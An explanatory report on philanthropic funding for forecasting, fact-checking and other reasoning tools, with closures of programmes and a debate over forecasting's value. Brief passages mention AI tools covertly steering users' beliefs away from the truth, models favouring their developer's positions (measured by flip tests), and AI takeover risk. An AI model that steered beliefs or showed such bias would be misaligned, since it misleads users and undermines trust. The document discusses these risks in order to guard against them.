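# Funding tools for collective reasoning about AI and other risks

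## What are these tools, and why do they need funders?

Collective epistemics is how well a group or a society forms, shares and corrects its beliefs. An epistemic tool is software, a service or a procedure meant to help people reach more accurate beliefs or better-founded decisions. Opinion polls and peer review are old examples. Many newer ones run on the internet and, increasingly, on AI. A few philanthropies have paid for much of this newer work, but the largest philanthropic fund dedicated to forecasting closed in March 2026.

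Part of the field is called "AI for epistemics". *AI for AI for Epistemics*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the phrase for both getting AI systems to give more truthful answers and building AI tools that improve their users' reasoning.

### The main families

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities for future events and combine them. Anyone can enter a probability on the website Metaculus, which publishes an aggregate. Metaculus has also run a forecasting series open only to AI forecasters. Good Judgment, a company cofounded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, sells forecasts by superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been among the most accurate in scored tournaments.

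Fact-checking and source-tracing tools check claims that people have already made. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write short corrections to a post, and X shows a correction to everyone only if people from across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI programs now write some of the notes, which people must still approve in the same way. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a more ambitious system that would trace any claim through its citations to the original data.

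Honesty tests apply the same scrutiny to AI systems. In a "flip test", the tester gives a model two versions of a scenario that differ only in which company or ideology holds a certain position. If the model judges the position more favorably when its own developer holds it, the difference is a measure of its bias.

Tools for deliberation and negotiation help people who disagree find what they can agree on. Polis, an open-source program that Taiwan's government has used in public consultations, has participants vote on one another's short statements and shows which statements win support from groups that otherwise vote differently. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes a neutral AI negotiator. Each side would tell it things they would not tell the other, and it would look for a bargain that suits both.

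Modelling and estimation software is for questions that need a calculation. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit, makes Squiggle, a small programming language in which the user enters ranges instead of single numbers. Someone who thinks a vaccine trial will cost between $5 million and $20 million enters that range, and the final result reflects that uncertainty.

Some of these families of tools are much easier to test than others. Forecasts have a ground truth, since people can check them against what actually happened. When a tool claims to clarify a confused debate, as Forethought points out, it is hard to tell a real clarification from one that merely feels satisfying. This difference is a large part of why forecasting has so much more evidence behind it than the other families.

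### Judgmental forecasting and how to score it

Judgmental forecasting is the use of human or AI judgment to estimate the probability of events for which no statistical model supplies one, such as a war between two nuclear powers or a government licensing AI models by 2028. A life insurer can work out from its records roughly how many of its sixty-year-old customers will die next year, but nobody has such records for these events.

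A single probability forecast can hardly ever be proven wrong by one outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast still allowed a 30% chance of that. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, and the first thing to check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

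Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a simple example, Ana and Ben each forecast whether the same ten bills will pass, and five do. Ana gives every bill a 50% chance. Ben gives 80% to five bills, of which four pass, and 20% to the other five, of which one passes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help a lobbyist decide which bills to fight.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Ana's gap is 0.5 on every bill, so her score is 0.25. Ben has eight gaps of 0.2 and two of 0.8, which gives (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If Ben had overconfidently rounded his forecasts to 100% and 0%, he would have had eight gaps of 0 and two of 1, for a score of 0.20, and his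 lead over Ana would have shrunk by almost half.

That last result is no accident of the numbers. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes that the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on *q*, so the whole expression is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If a tournament scored the plain gap instead of the squared one, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, and would do best to exaggerate.

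A funder can compare such scores only when the forecasters answered the same questions, because anyone can get close to zero, the perfect score, by forecasting near-certain events such as sunrises. The funder also can't tell from a score whether the question was worth asking or whether the people who made the decision used the forecast (uptake).

### Why the market supplies too few of them

Accurate shared beliefs are what economists call a public good. One person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Suppose a careful public estimate of next winter's flu deaths costs $1 million to produce and is worth 50 cents to each of 20 million people. Its total value is $10 million, ten times its cost. But no reader would pay more than 50 cents for it, and once a newspaper has printed the number, nobody needs to pay for it.

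Forethought estimated in late 2025 that an AI-written context note would cost between one and ten cents per post. That might be too much to spend for each reader, but it is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. However, no single reader has a reason to pay for the others. A tool that flagged misleading rhetoric sentence by sentence would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps hundreds of dollars, per hour of reading if each reader ran it separately.

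A producer can sell forecasts privately, as Good Judgment does to its clients. This solves the payment problem, but the forecasts then inform the clients rather than the public.

The people who would benefit from these tools are also often not the people with the budget to buy them. If a health ministry prepares badly for an epidemic, patients suffer most of the harm, but the officials who would have to buy the forecasts might be embarrassed by a public record of them. This problem is especially severe for tools that rate the reliability of public figures, because people with bad ratings have a strong reason to attack the tool and perhaps, as Forethought suggests, to build rival ones. Forethought also warns that AI companies may have an incentive to maximise engagement with their products, which may not leave users with accurate beliefs.

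A lack of paying customers is therefore weak evidence that a tool is worthless. But that doesn't mean any particular tool deserves a grant, because a public good can be undersupplied and still not be worth its cost.

### Prediction markets as a contrast

One kind of forecasting has no trouble finding money. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 40 cents is thus supposed to represent a 40% chance, as Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains. Investors put the value of Kalshi, the largest US exchange of this kind, at $22 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *Did Prediction Markets Cause the Crypto Crash?*

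Trading on prediction markets reached a record $123.6 billion in October 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), which took the figure from the crypto arm of the venture firm a16z. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) puts that month's trading at $98.15 billion on Kalshi and $14.77 billion on the US exchange of its main rival, Polymarket.

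These figures overstate the money at stake because they count each contract at the $1 it might pay, not the price the buyer paid. The distortion is worst for parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's volume on a record Saturday in September. Their face value was over $1.1 billion, but bettors staked only $4.1 million on them. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) attributes about $68 billion of Kalshi's roughly $142 billion in third-quarter volume to parlays. A better measure of commitment is open interest, the money in contracts still awaiting an outcome. *Charts* (Holloway and Hackett) put it at $1.48 billion in mid-June, then a record. Even so, the industry is large and profitable. Kalshi took $18.2 million in fees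 on that Saturday in September.

Very little of the trading concerns questions that a government or a safety researcher would ask. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a combined July volume of $53 billion for the two exchanges, of which 79% was on sport, 14% on cryptocurrency and under 2% on politics. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) found a similar pattern in November: sport and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume over 30 days, and finance and economics together made up less than 1%.

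These markets cover elections better than any other civic subject, but even there, trading is light outside the famous races. Traders put $2.7 billion into about 34,000 markets on the 2026 US midterms. Nearly half of those markets had less than $1,000 of trading, according to Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026), and a modest bet can shift the odds in a market that small.

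The pattern arises because an exchange collects fees from people who trade, not from people who only read the prices. The asset manager Franklin Templeton told Chernikova that it takes no positions on specific events but uses prediction-market data to inform its investment views. Because that data is free, such use gives an exchange no reason to list dull but important questions. Demand from businesses that want to insure themselves against an event also looks small so far. A Houston broker pitched the contracts to its longtime power and gas clients, expecting at least a token trade on gas storage data, but none of them traded. The problem is worse for long-range risks. A contract on a disaster in 2040 ties up money for years, and nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct.

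Kalshi's founders argue that the dominance of sport is a phase and that other categories are growing faster, according to a spring 2026 account by the venture firm a16z, an investor in the company. Pew Research Center's monthly figures partly support them. Sport fell from about 90% of Kalshi's volume in October 2025 to 77% in March 2026. But the share then stopped falling (it was 78% in July), and cryptocurrency filled the gap. Monthly trading on politics hardly grew in dollars while the exchange as a whole grew ninefold. A subsidy for forecasting therefore has to go toward the right questions, because the market already supplies plenty of trading.

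### The connection with AI risk

Some funders and researchers entered this field because they worry about AI. *Forecasting research and implementation*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the general form of their argument: governments and other institutions often leave high-stakes judgement calls to a handful of people, human judgement is prone to bias, and there is some evidence that systematic methods improve it. AI makes the case more pressing because the decisions may come quickly, while courts, elections and scientific replication take months or years to correct mistakes.

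In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden goes further and argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Finnveden thinks few powerful people want AI systems to seize control, but many underestimate the danger. If people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about this risk, Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half.

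This is one person's estimate, not the output of a model, and it depends heavily on what counts as "unforced". Two AI companies might both see the danger accurately and race anyway because each fears the other will get there first. Better forecasts would not help them much, but tools for negotiating and verifying an agreement might. The argument for forecasting and fact-checking is strongest where the problem is ignorance or honest disagreement.

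People disagree deeply about AI, and Finnveden gives a reason to start work on the tools before those disagreements become more entrenched. People who believe they are right will expect a sound method to vindicate them, so they may support it in advance, but they may fight it once they learn that it will contradict them.

### Whether better AI will supply the tools anyway

The opposite view is that these tools need no special funding, because general-purpose AI will do the same work. Chatbots can already look up a quotation, compare sources and estimate the probability of an event. A charity that spends two years building a fact-checker around today's models may find that next year's models check facts better on their own. The grant would then have little counterfactual impact, meaning that much the same would have happened without it.

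People in the field accept much of this. Finnveden advises against projects that more computing power will make obsolete, and against problems that industry already has reason to spend heavily on. Forethought expects that anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly as AI takes over more of research and development. It also thinks people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting tools.

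Forethought argues for acting early partly because tools that arrive after the important decisions cannot help people make them. It is fairly confident that several useful tools could be built now but have not been. The public-good argument would lead us to expect this gap, but the gap would also exist if few people wanted the tools, and in that case funding development would not fix it.

The other part of the case for funding concerns trust, where better models do not obviously help. Forethought names two dangers. The first is epistemic misalignment, in which a tool steers its users' beliefs away from the truth without being detected. This is most likely where there is no ground truth to check the tool against. The second is trust lock-in, in which a tool remains widely trusted because people adopted it early, even though it does not deserve that trust. A more capable assistant could make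 either problem worse because it would be more persuasive and more widely used. Its maker is also badly placed to certify its honesty, so the need for independent testing is the part of the case for funding that is hardest to dismiss.

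## Which philanthropies have paid, and what became of the programmes?

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of judgmental forecasting. It mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grantmakers also use forecasting themselves, often putting probabilities on the results they expect from a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* dates its first grants in the field to 2015. Forecasting became a separate programme in 2024, and by late 2025 Open Philanthropy counted 31 grants worth more than $44 million. The programme was meant to produce more good forecasts relevant to high-stakes decisions and to get decision-makers to take them into account.

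### Where the money went

Three recipients received most of the money. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Philip Tetlock founded with colleagues, received the largest single grant, $10.08 million over three years, in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes the purpose as advancing the science of forecasting and making it more relevant to policy. The institute had already received $6.3 million to build a new platform and test forecasting techniques, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. Metaculus received $11.9 million in the five grants that Open Philanthropy lists, nearly all to develop its platform. A University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security received just under $8 million from Open Philanthropy for two forecasting platforms meant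 to help answer policymakers' questions.

These grants total about $36 million. Open Philanthropy booked some of them to other programmes, so not all of that money is part of the $44 million.

The other grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic — AI Forecasting Research* records $610,000 for Mantic, which works on AI forecasters, $550,000 for Sage, which makes forecasting software, and $200,000 for the Swift Centre to run workshops for British policymakers. Open Philanthropy also gave FutureSearch $356,000 to automate the writing of forecasting questions. Its *Good Judgment Inc* lists three grants that simply bought forecasts, on COVID-19, bird flu and the danger of power-seeking AI. These three cost $456,500 in total, and Metaculus received about 26 times that amount.

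In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster at the Swift Centre complained that Coefficient Giving often ignored the people with the most interesting projects and gave a little more to incumbents instead. The forecaster has an obvious interest, but the list of grants does show heavy concentration. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a public platform needs staff and servers every year and few others will pay for them.

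Another commenter on the post counted $15.9 million in grants from the forecasting programme in 2025, nearly two-thirds of it from the award to the Forecasting Research Institute. That award covers three years, so the total overstates what grantees had to spend in 2025, and the institute should have money from the award until about the start of 2028.

The post itself puts the effective altruism movement's total spending on forecasting at close to $100 million, but that figure is less reliable. It included millions of dollars for the Swift Centre, and a member replied that the centre had received far less and earned most of its income from clients. The post's writer, who had added up the totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, promised a correction.

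### The last call for proposals

The programme's last open competition closed on 6 February 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited projects in two areas. "AI for forecasting" covered AI systems that make forecasts or help with parts of the work, such as explaining a forecast or breaking a vague question into measurable ones. "AI for sound reasoning" covered tests of whether AI models reason honestly and consistently, and tools such as fact-checkers and argument analysers. The request also suggested a program that would read a debate between two people and propose bets they could make with each other. Coefficient Giving was more confident about the forecasting area and expected to fund more projects there.

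It planned to spend $8–10 million in total. A typical project would get between $100,000 and $1 million and last from six months to two years. Nonprofits, companies and individuals anywhere in the world could apply, but companies and individuals had to meet a higher standard. Universities could add no more than 10% for overheads.

Assessors were to judge how likely a project was to succeed, and how much it could affect high-stakes decisions if it did. Signs of likely success included a realistic budget and plan, similar projects that had worked, and a relevant background, such as machine learning, forecasting, academic research or a previous app with many users.

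To show potential impact, applicants had to explain how their project would make forecasts more accurate or more relevant, or improve the reasoning behind important decisions. They also had to say how their approach differed from the current standard and why it would do better. A proposal for another accuracy benchmark, for example, needed a strong case that it would improve on existing ones.

The call defined "relevant" forecasts more strictly than usual, as those that concern something consequential and also help somebody choose what to do. In Coefficient Giving's example, a rise in a candidate's chance of winning an election from 45% to 60% may be important news, but it doesn't give most people a reason to do anything differently. A forecast of emissions with and without a particular carbon tax is more useful, because a legislator can use it to decide how to vote on the tax.

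An application was also stronger if the team had experience with high-stakes decision-makers or evidence that such people wanted the tool, or if the project was linked to global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI. Neither was required. It is surprising that evidence of demand was optional in a programme meant to improve decisions. A team could have won $1 million for a very accurate forecaster without naming one official or executive who would consult it. This makes some sense for research, since nobody can recruit users for a method that may not work, but much less for a finished product.

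Coefficient Giving also considered whether such grants might do harm by speeding up AI capabilities, for instance by generating useful training data. It judged the net effect more likely to be good, because the sums were modest and the grants focused on applying models rather than fundamentally improving them.

On 25 February, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving added a notice that it was winding down the fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. The notice gives no new total and the page does not name the winners, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $8–10 million Coefficient Giving spent, or whether the sound-reasoning half received any money.

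### The closure

The fund became inactive on 30 March 2026, about two years after forecasting became a separate programme. Coefficient Giving says it continues to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It has given no public reason for the closure, either in its two notices or in its regular 2026 updates on the Effective Altruism Forum.

A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. The organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, its highest total ever, and by the commenter's count forecasting received about 1.6% of that. It planned to grow further in 2026. That year it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets, together with the charity evaluator GiveWell, and opened Project Tailwind, a call for ambitious AI safety projects. Its president wrote that transformative AI may arrive soon and described an expansion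 of its work on AI and biosecurity. The pattern of spending suggests that the organisation no longer funds forecasting as a cause in its own right, only as a way of serving other causes, but this is a guess.

Some people welcomed the change. One commenter on the forum post thought forecasting grants would become more useful, because the other funds would presumably judge them by the same criteria as their other grants. The post's writer, who had wanted the fund to close, still did not expect Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the closure cut the money by perhaps two-thirds from its unusually high 2025 level. The closure also removed the only large budget for which forecasting projects did not have to compete with projects on other topics, such as detecting deceptive AI systems.

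### Fellowships and small grants

The Future of Life Foundation, an incubator for organisations that work on risks from AI, funds people at an earlier stage. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran for 12 weeks from July to October 2025. Fellows worked on pilot projects to help people reason and coordinate. They received a stipend of $25,000–50,000, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and expert advice. At the end, the foundation invited them to present their work to possible funders, including itself.

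This arrangement suits a capable engineer or researcher who has no organisation yet and may not have settled on a project. It is less suited to finding out whether anybody will use the result, because 12 weeks is barely enough to build a first version, so most of the value depends on what happens next. Someone involved in the fellowship told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, several of them with the foundation's support, and that further fellowships were uncertain. Fellows who looked for money elsewhere had about four months before Coefficient Giving's call closed.

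The Cosmos Institute, which supports people building AI for what it calls human flourishing, makes much smaller grants. With FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, it offers a pool of $1 million in cash and computing credits for AI that helps people seek the truth. According to Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants*, a typical award is $1,000–10,000, and the recipient has 90 days to build a working prototype. The latest round closed on 26 July 2026.

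The largest group of grantees Cosmos Institute has announced has 80 projects, 33 of them in the truth-seeking track. They include a tool that maps whether a claim is corroborated, is contested or rests on a single source, a ledger that records how AI answers change over time, and a test of whether the evidence an AI forecaster looks up improves its forecasts. If all 33 received the usual maximum, their grants would total $330,000, less than many single projects under Coefficient Giving's call.

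Grants of this size are a good way to try many ideas quickly, including ones that a careful committee would reject. Most of the successes the Cosmos Institute reports are conference papers, new companies and further research positions. One grantee later co-founded a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. These are reasonable results for a few thousand dollars, but the institute picked the examples itself, and they are little evidence of uptake. Prototypes also need further funding to cover server costs in their second year.

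ACX Grants, run by the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts applications on every kind of subject. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that 42 of 654 applications, about 6%, were funded. Sentinel, a team of superforecasters that watches for early signs of disaster, received $50,000, as did David Rozado, a professor who measures political bias in AI models, and Markus Englund, whose software looks for fabricated data in scientific papers. A project to tune AI forecasters received $25,000, and one to make prediction markets easier for ordinary people to read received $5,000.

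Englund's application shows that working software with early results can persuade such a funder. The software had already scanned 92 published papers and found irregularities in five. Two of the five had been corrected, and a third seemed likely to be retracted. The grant pays to scan another 20,000 papers. Volunteer experts evaluate the shortlisted applications, so the programme can consider unusual proposals cheaply, but it makes one-off grants at irregular intervals. Astral Codex Ten expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027.

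### Pooled funding

Some donors would rather share the work of choosing what to fund. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) describes one way to do this, the S-Process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund developed. Several evaluators each rank the applicants, and each donor then decides which evaluators to rely on and how heavily. If more than one donor wants to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one donor with $6 million to give and another with $2 million both want to fund a $400,000 fact-checking project, the first pays $300,000 and the second $100,000.

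This helps unusual projects because one evaluator who thinks highly of a project may be enough, if some donor trusts that evaluator. The method and its offshoots have distributed more than $100 million. A new scheme, Lightcone Commons, also uses it. It expected to give out $15–25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Its donors include Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Individuals, companies and organisations outside the United States can apply.

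The title of that post refers to the Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made small grants to early-stage projects, including some on forecasting and reasoning. In 2026 its managers decided to step back and close it. They direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor's mandate is limited to AI, which had already become the old fund's main focus in practice, although its mandate covered the long-term future in general. The new fund keeps a useful open call, through which people without connections can apply at any time.

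### Paying for results after the fact

All the instruments described so far require a funder to guess which projects will work. Retroactive funders instead pay for results once they exist. Open Philanthropy did this on a small scale when it gave the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 prize for its published account of a 2022 tournament on existential risks.

Such a prize can persuade people to begin work only if it is announced in advance; otherwise it can only reward good work already done. It also has to be large enough to cover the failures. A team that spends $100,000 on a tool with a one-in-five chance of success needs a prize of $500,000 to break even on average, and most small teams could not survive four failures for each success. One answer is an impact certificate, which gives an investor a claim on any later prize in return for paying the team's costs now. ACX Grants planned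 such certificates for its 2025 round but had not yet dealt with them when it announced the results.

A commenter on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), who was trying to get back into AI safety grantmaking, guessed that retroactive payment could let grantmakers handle 10 to 100 times as much money, and that a $10 million fund might be enough to start. That would matter most if a shortage of evaluators were holding the field back. But in *Closing the LTFF*, a manager of the LTFF thinks the greater shortage is of people who notice important and underrated considerations.

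Retroactive funding suits forecasting best, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Judges of a tool meant to clarify a debate would still be guessing at its value after the fact. Retroactive funding also works only if builders believe the funder will still be there in a few years. They have some reason to doubt that in this field, so a serious prize would need its money set aside at the start.

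### What happened to QURI

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) operated through most of these changes. Ozzie Gooen founded it in 2019 to build software for careful reasoning, mainly for researchers trying to do as much good as possible. Over about seven years it created Squiggle and several other programs, maintained an estimation tool called Guesstimate, and published more than 90 forum posts. Its staff was always small, and in the last year it was mainly Gooen.

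*Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* reports that by June 2022 the institute had received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund was the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it ended when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Later funders included Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Foresight Institute.

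In 2026 Gooen announced that QURI would stop developing software and doing research. Squiggle and Guesstimate would keep running, and two older projects would end. QURI has enough committed money to cover servers, software upkeep and bookkeeping for at least four years. Gooen attributed the decision to a tight budget for computing power, a growing belief that advanced AI might arrive soon, and an offer to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

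In the discussion below the announcement, a reader offered to take over QURI and asked whether $1 million over two years was realistic. Gooen doubted it would be easy to raise. QURI had mostly asked for much less, one year at a time, and had still struggled to raise money. Most funders in the effective altruism movement now concentrated on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risk. The FTX Future Fund had been interested in this kind of work for a while, and Coefficient Giving later had a forecasting fund, "but both closed fairly quickly."

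Unstable funding alone did not end QURI, and its founder might have left for DeepMind even with a secure budget. But it probably made the organisation more fragile. A group that raises money a year at a time will find it hard to promise an engineer a long-term job, and when its one remaining full-time employee leaves, there is nobody to take over. Gooen said a successor would inherit little besides the software, because QURI had a simple brand and a small community but no staff.

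Selling the software was another option, but Gooen had considered it and argued against it. The market was small, a company would probably have had to change direction to find a larger one, and commercial work would have taken time away from the researchers QURI meant to help. Gooen also doubted that Squiggle offered enough to build a large company on, especially as general AI models grew more powerful. Philanthropies that fund such software also run the risk that these models will make it obsolete.

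### Money from AI companies' employees

Many people in the field hope that employees of AI companies will replace the funders that left. *Closing the LTFF* reports significant interest among funders in how to spend billions of dollars from these employees. Gooen thought it quite possible that money from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, would change the situation for epistemic tools, but had not seen this happen by mid-2026.

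Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. As of early December, no funder appears to have announced a grant from the proceeds for forecasting or other epistemic tools. This is weak evidence about future grants, because only a few weeks have passed and companies commonly bar employees from selling shares for some months after an offering. Much of the money may eventually pass through funds already looking for AI safety projects, where a forecasting group would face the same competition as it now does at Coefficient Giving.

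### What a proposer must now show

Now that the dedicated fund is gone, an applicant can no longer assume that the person reading the proposal already cares about forecasting. A proposal to Navigating Transformative AI or Lightcone Commons has to explain what the project would do about AI, and why it would do more than a safety project of the same cost. The proposal would be stronger if it named a decision, such as whether a company should release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and said which forecast could change that decision, because the claim that better forecasts improve decisions is too general.

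It is also hard to make a case for funding better accuracy alone. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, wrote in the forum discussion that further work on precise calibration was probably not worthwhile because, as far as they knew, no important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63% and one of 65%. Financial firms could profit from that difference, but they can pay for the work themselves. These were personal views, but the grantmaker had investigated Founders Pledge's most recent large grant in the field, which helped an international security think tank start its own forecasting practice. Almost everyone the grantmaker interviewed saw the accurate probabilities as something like a by-product and cared more about the process, which makes people ask useful questions and state their disagreements openly.

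An applicant to such a funder would do well to get a host institution's agreement to take part before applying. Evidence of demand, which Coefficient Giving's call treated as optional, is the most useful thing a new proposal could include, and the best evidence is paying customers. The Swift Centre, for example, earns most of its income from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions, and it can show a funder those contracts. Payment is an unfair test for tools that bring a small benefit to many people, such as a free fact-checker. Proposals for these tools might instead report how many people return to a prototype.

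Prototypes are now cheap enough that a funder can reasonably expect one. A few thousand dollars from the Cosmos Institute, or a few weeks with an AI coding assistant, may be enough to build one and try it on real users. An applicant who asks for $500,000 with only a plan will look weak compared with someone like Englund, who had already found the errors.

The budget should also cover the period after the grant ends. Keeping a simple program online costs little, as QURI's reserve for four years of maintenance suggests, but keeping the people who can improve it costs far more. The two funds that took the most interest in this work both closed within a few years, so a group that needs a new grant every twelve months is taking a serious risk. It would be safer to have two funders whose grants end at different times, or a smaller project that one grant can finish.

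## Did the money spent on forecasting improve decisions?

Marcus Abramovitch wrote the 2026 forum post calling for an end to forecasting grants. He is an unusual critic because he is very good at forecasting and would gain status if people thought the skill was useful. For about a year he was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money on future events, and he has won tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket.

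The post drew long replies from Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, and Adam Siegel, who has sold forecasting software to organisations for 20 years. Nearly everyone in the discussion accepts that there is little public evidence that forecasting has improved decisions. They disagree about why, and so about what a funder should do next.

### The case for stopping

Abramovitch puts the amount spent on forecasting at close to $100 million, a figure he later promised to correct, plus thousands of person-years, for which he gives no calculation. The exact total matters little to the argument, because even the $44 million that Open Philanthropy counted in its own programme is enough to expect some results.

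He then argues that supporters of forecasting start with the tool and ask how it could improve decisions, much as supporters of blockchain look for uses for theirs. He thinks they should start with a problem and choose whichever tool solves it. He reasons that if forecasts were very useful, funders would spend most of their money on teams to answer important questions, or on subsidies for markets on those questions. Instead, they spent it mainly on platforms and software. Open Philanthropy's grants fit this description, since Metaculus received far more for its platform than Good Judgment did for supplying forecasts.

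One commenter objected that light bulbs and steam engines also went through decades of failure, and that a half-developed tool can save years when the right problem comes along. That is true of some inventions, but the same argument would justify funding almost any tool, so it doesn't help a funder choose between them.

Abramovitch's central premise is that nobody can point to a decision that forecasting demonstrably improved. Abramovitch contrasts this with other causes the same movement funds. Campaigners have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation has saved about 200,000 lives.

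The few counterexamples are small or disputed. In a short forum thread, *When has forecasting been useful for you?*, one person said they knew of a Ukrainian who moved days before the Russian invasion because of the forecast on Metaculus. But someone in the same thread who says they were there reports that Metaculus tried several times to use forecasting for its own decisions and still does not do so. A critic of Abramovitch's post credited Open Philanthropy's research on how hard it is to grow meat in factories with moving millions of dollars to better uses, such as campaigns against cages. Another commenter doubted that this research had moved people in the right direction.

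Hits-based giving means funding many projects that are likely to fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Abramovitch accepts that forecasting was once a reasonable bet of this kind. His last premise is that a funder who justifies grants this way has to stop when the big successes don't happen.

The strength of this argument depends on how many great successes the funder should have expected. If each of the 31 grants in Open Philanthropy's programme had an independent 10% chance of a great success, the chance of none would be 0.9³¹, or about 4%, so having none would be strong evidence that the funder had been too optimistic. If each grant had only a 5% chance, the chance of none would be about 20%, and the evidence would be much weaker.

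Two things weaken it further. Most of the money went to three recipients, so the programme had fewer independent chances of success than it had grants. Some successes might also be secret. If half of all successes had to stay confidential, a 10% chance of success would give only a 5% chance of a visible one, and outsiders would again see no successes about 20% of the time.

Abramovitch also tries to explain why the grants continued. He argues that forecasting is an enjoyable game that lets people be right when others are wrong, and that it has become part of the movement's culture. He adds that moving a market on some AI question from 57% to 53% feels like useful work. He may be partly right, but he offers little evidence beyond his own experience, and the case for stopping the grants doesn't depend on this explanation.

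### Is the yearly cost $10 million or $25 million?

One commenter on the post thought Abramovitch had exaggerated the spending. The commenter estimated that perhaps $10 million a year came from donors who focus on AI and the long-term future, and less than $2 million from animal-welfare donors. The commenter thought even the $10 million had to include projects quite unlike a forecasting platform, such as *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

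Abramovitch replied that the true figure was closer to $25 million, because other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, also make many forecasting grants. He agreed that the total depends on which grants one counts.

Neither of them published a list of grants, but the forecasting programme's own total gives a rough check. The programme's 2025 grants came to $15.9 million, or about $9 million if the Forecasting Research Institute's large award is spread over its three years. That nearly accounts for the lower estimate, but the higher one would require about $16 million a year from elsewhere. Some money did come from elsewhere. For example, Open Philanthropy used its AI risk budget to give Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments between AI models and humans.

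The same critic argued, more importantly, that most of this money would never have gone to hens or malaria nets. The donors would otherwise probably have spent it on other AI work, so forecasting only has to be better than that. This makes Abramovitch's comparisons with hens and malaria nets irrelevant to a donor who has already chosen AI. But forecasting may still compare poorly with other AI work, because Abramovitch can also point to AI laws that advocates helped to pass or nearly pass.

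### The reply from the Forecasting Research Institute

Rosenberg shares many of Abramovitch's concerns but thinks forecasting has achieved more than outsiders can see. He says the institute has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will add as its models become more capable. He says it has also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies. He later added that this work was mostly about AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks and which safeguards would reduce them.

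He also distinguishes the institute's work from prediction markets and public platforms, which attract much of Abramovitch's scorn. The institute often asks conditional questions, such as how much a certain safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It pays experts whom officials already trust, along with superforecasters, to answer them. Markets handle such questions badly and give traders an incentive to keep their reasoning private. Rosenberg says that serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers mostly began in the last few years, so he thinks the field has had less time to do this than the total spending suggests.

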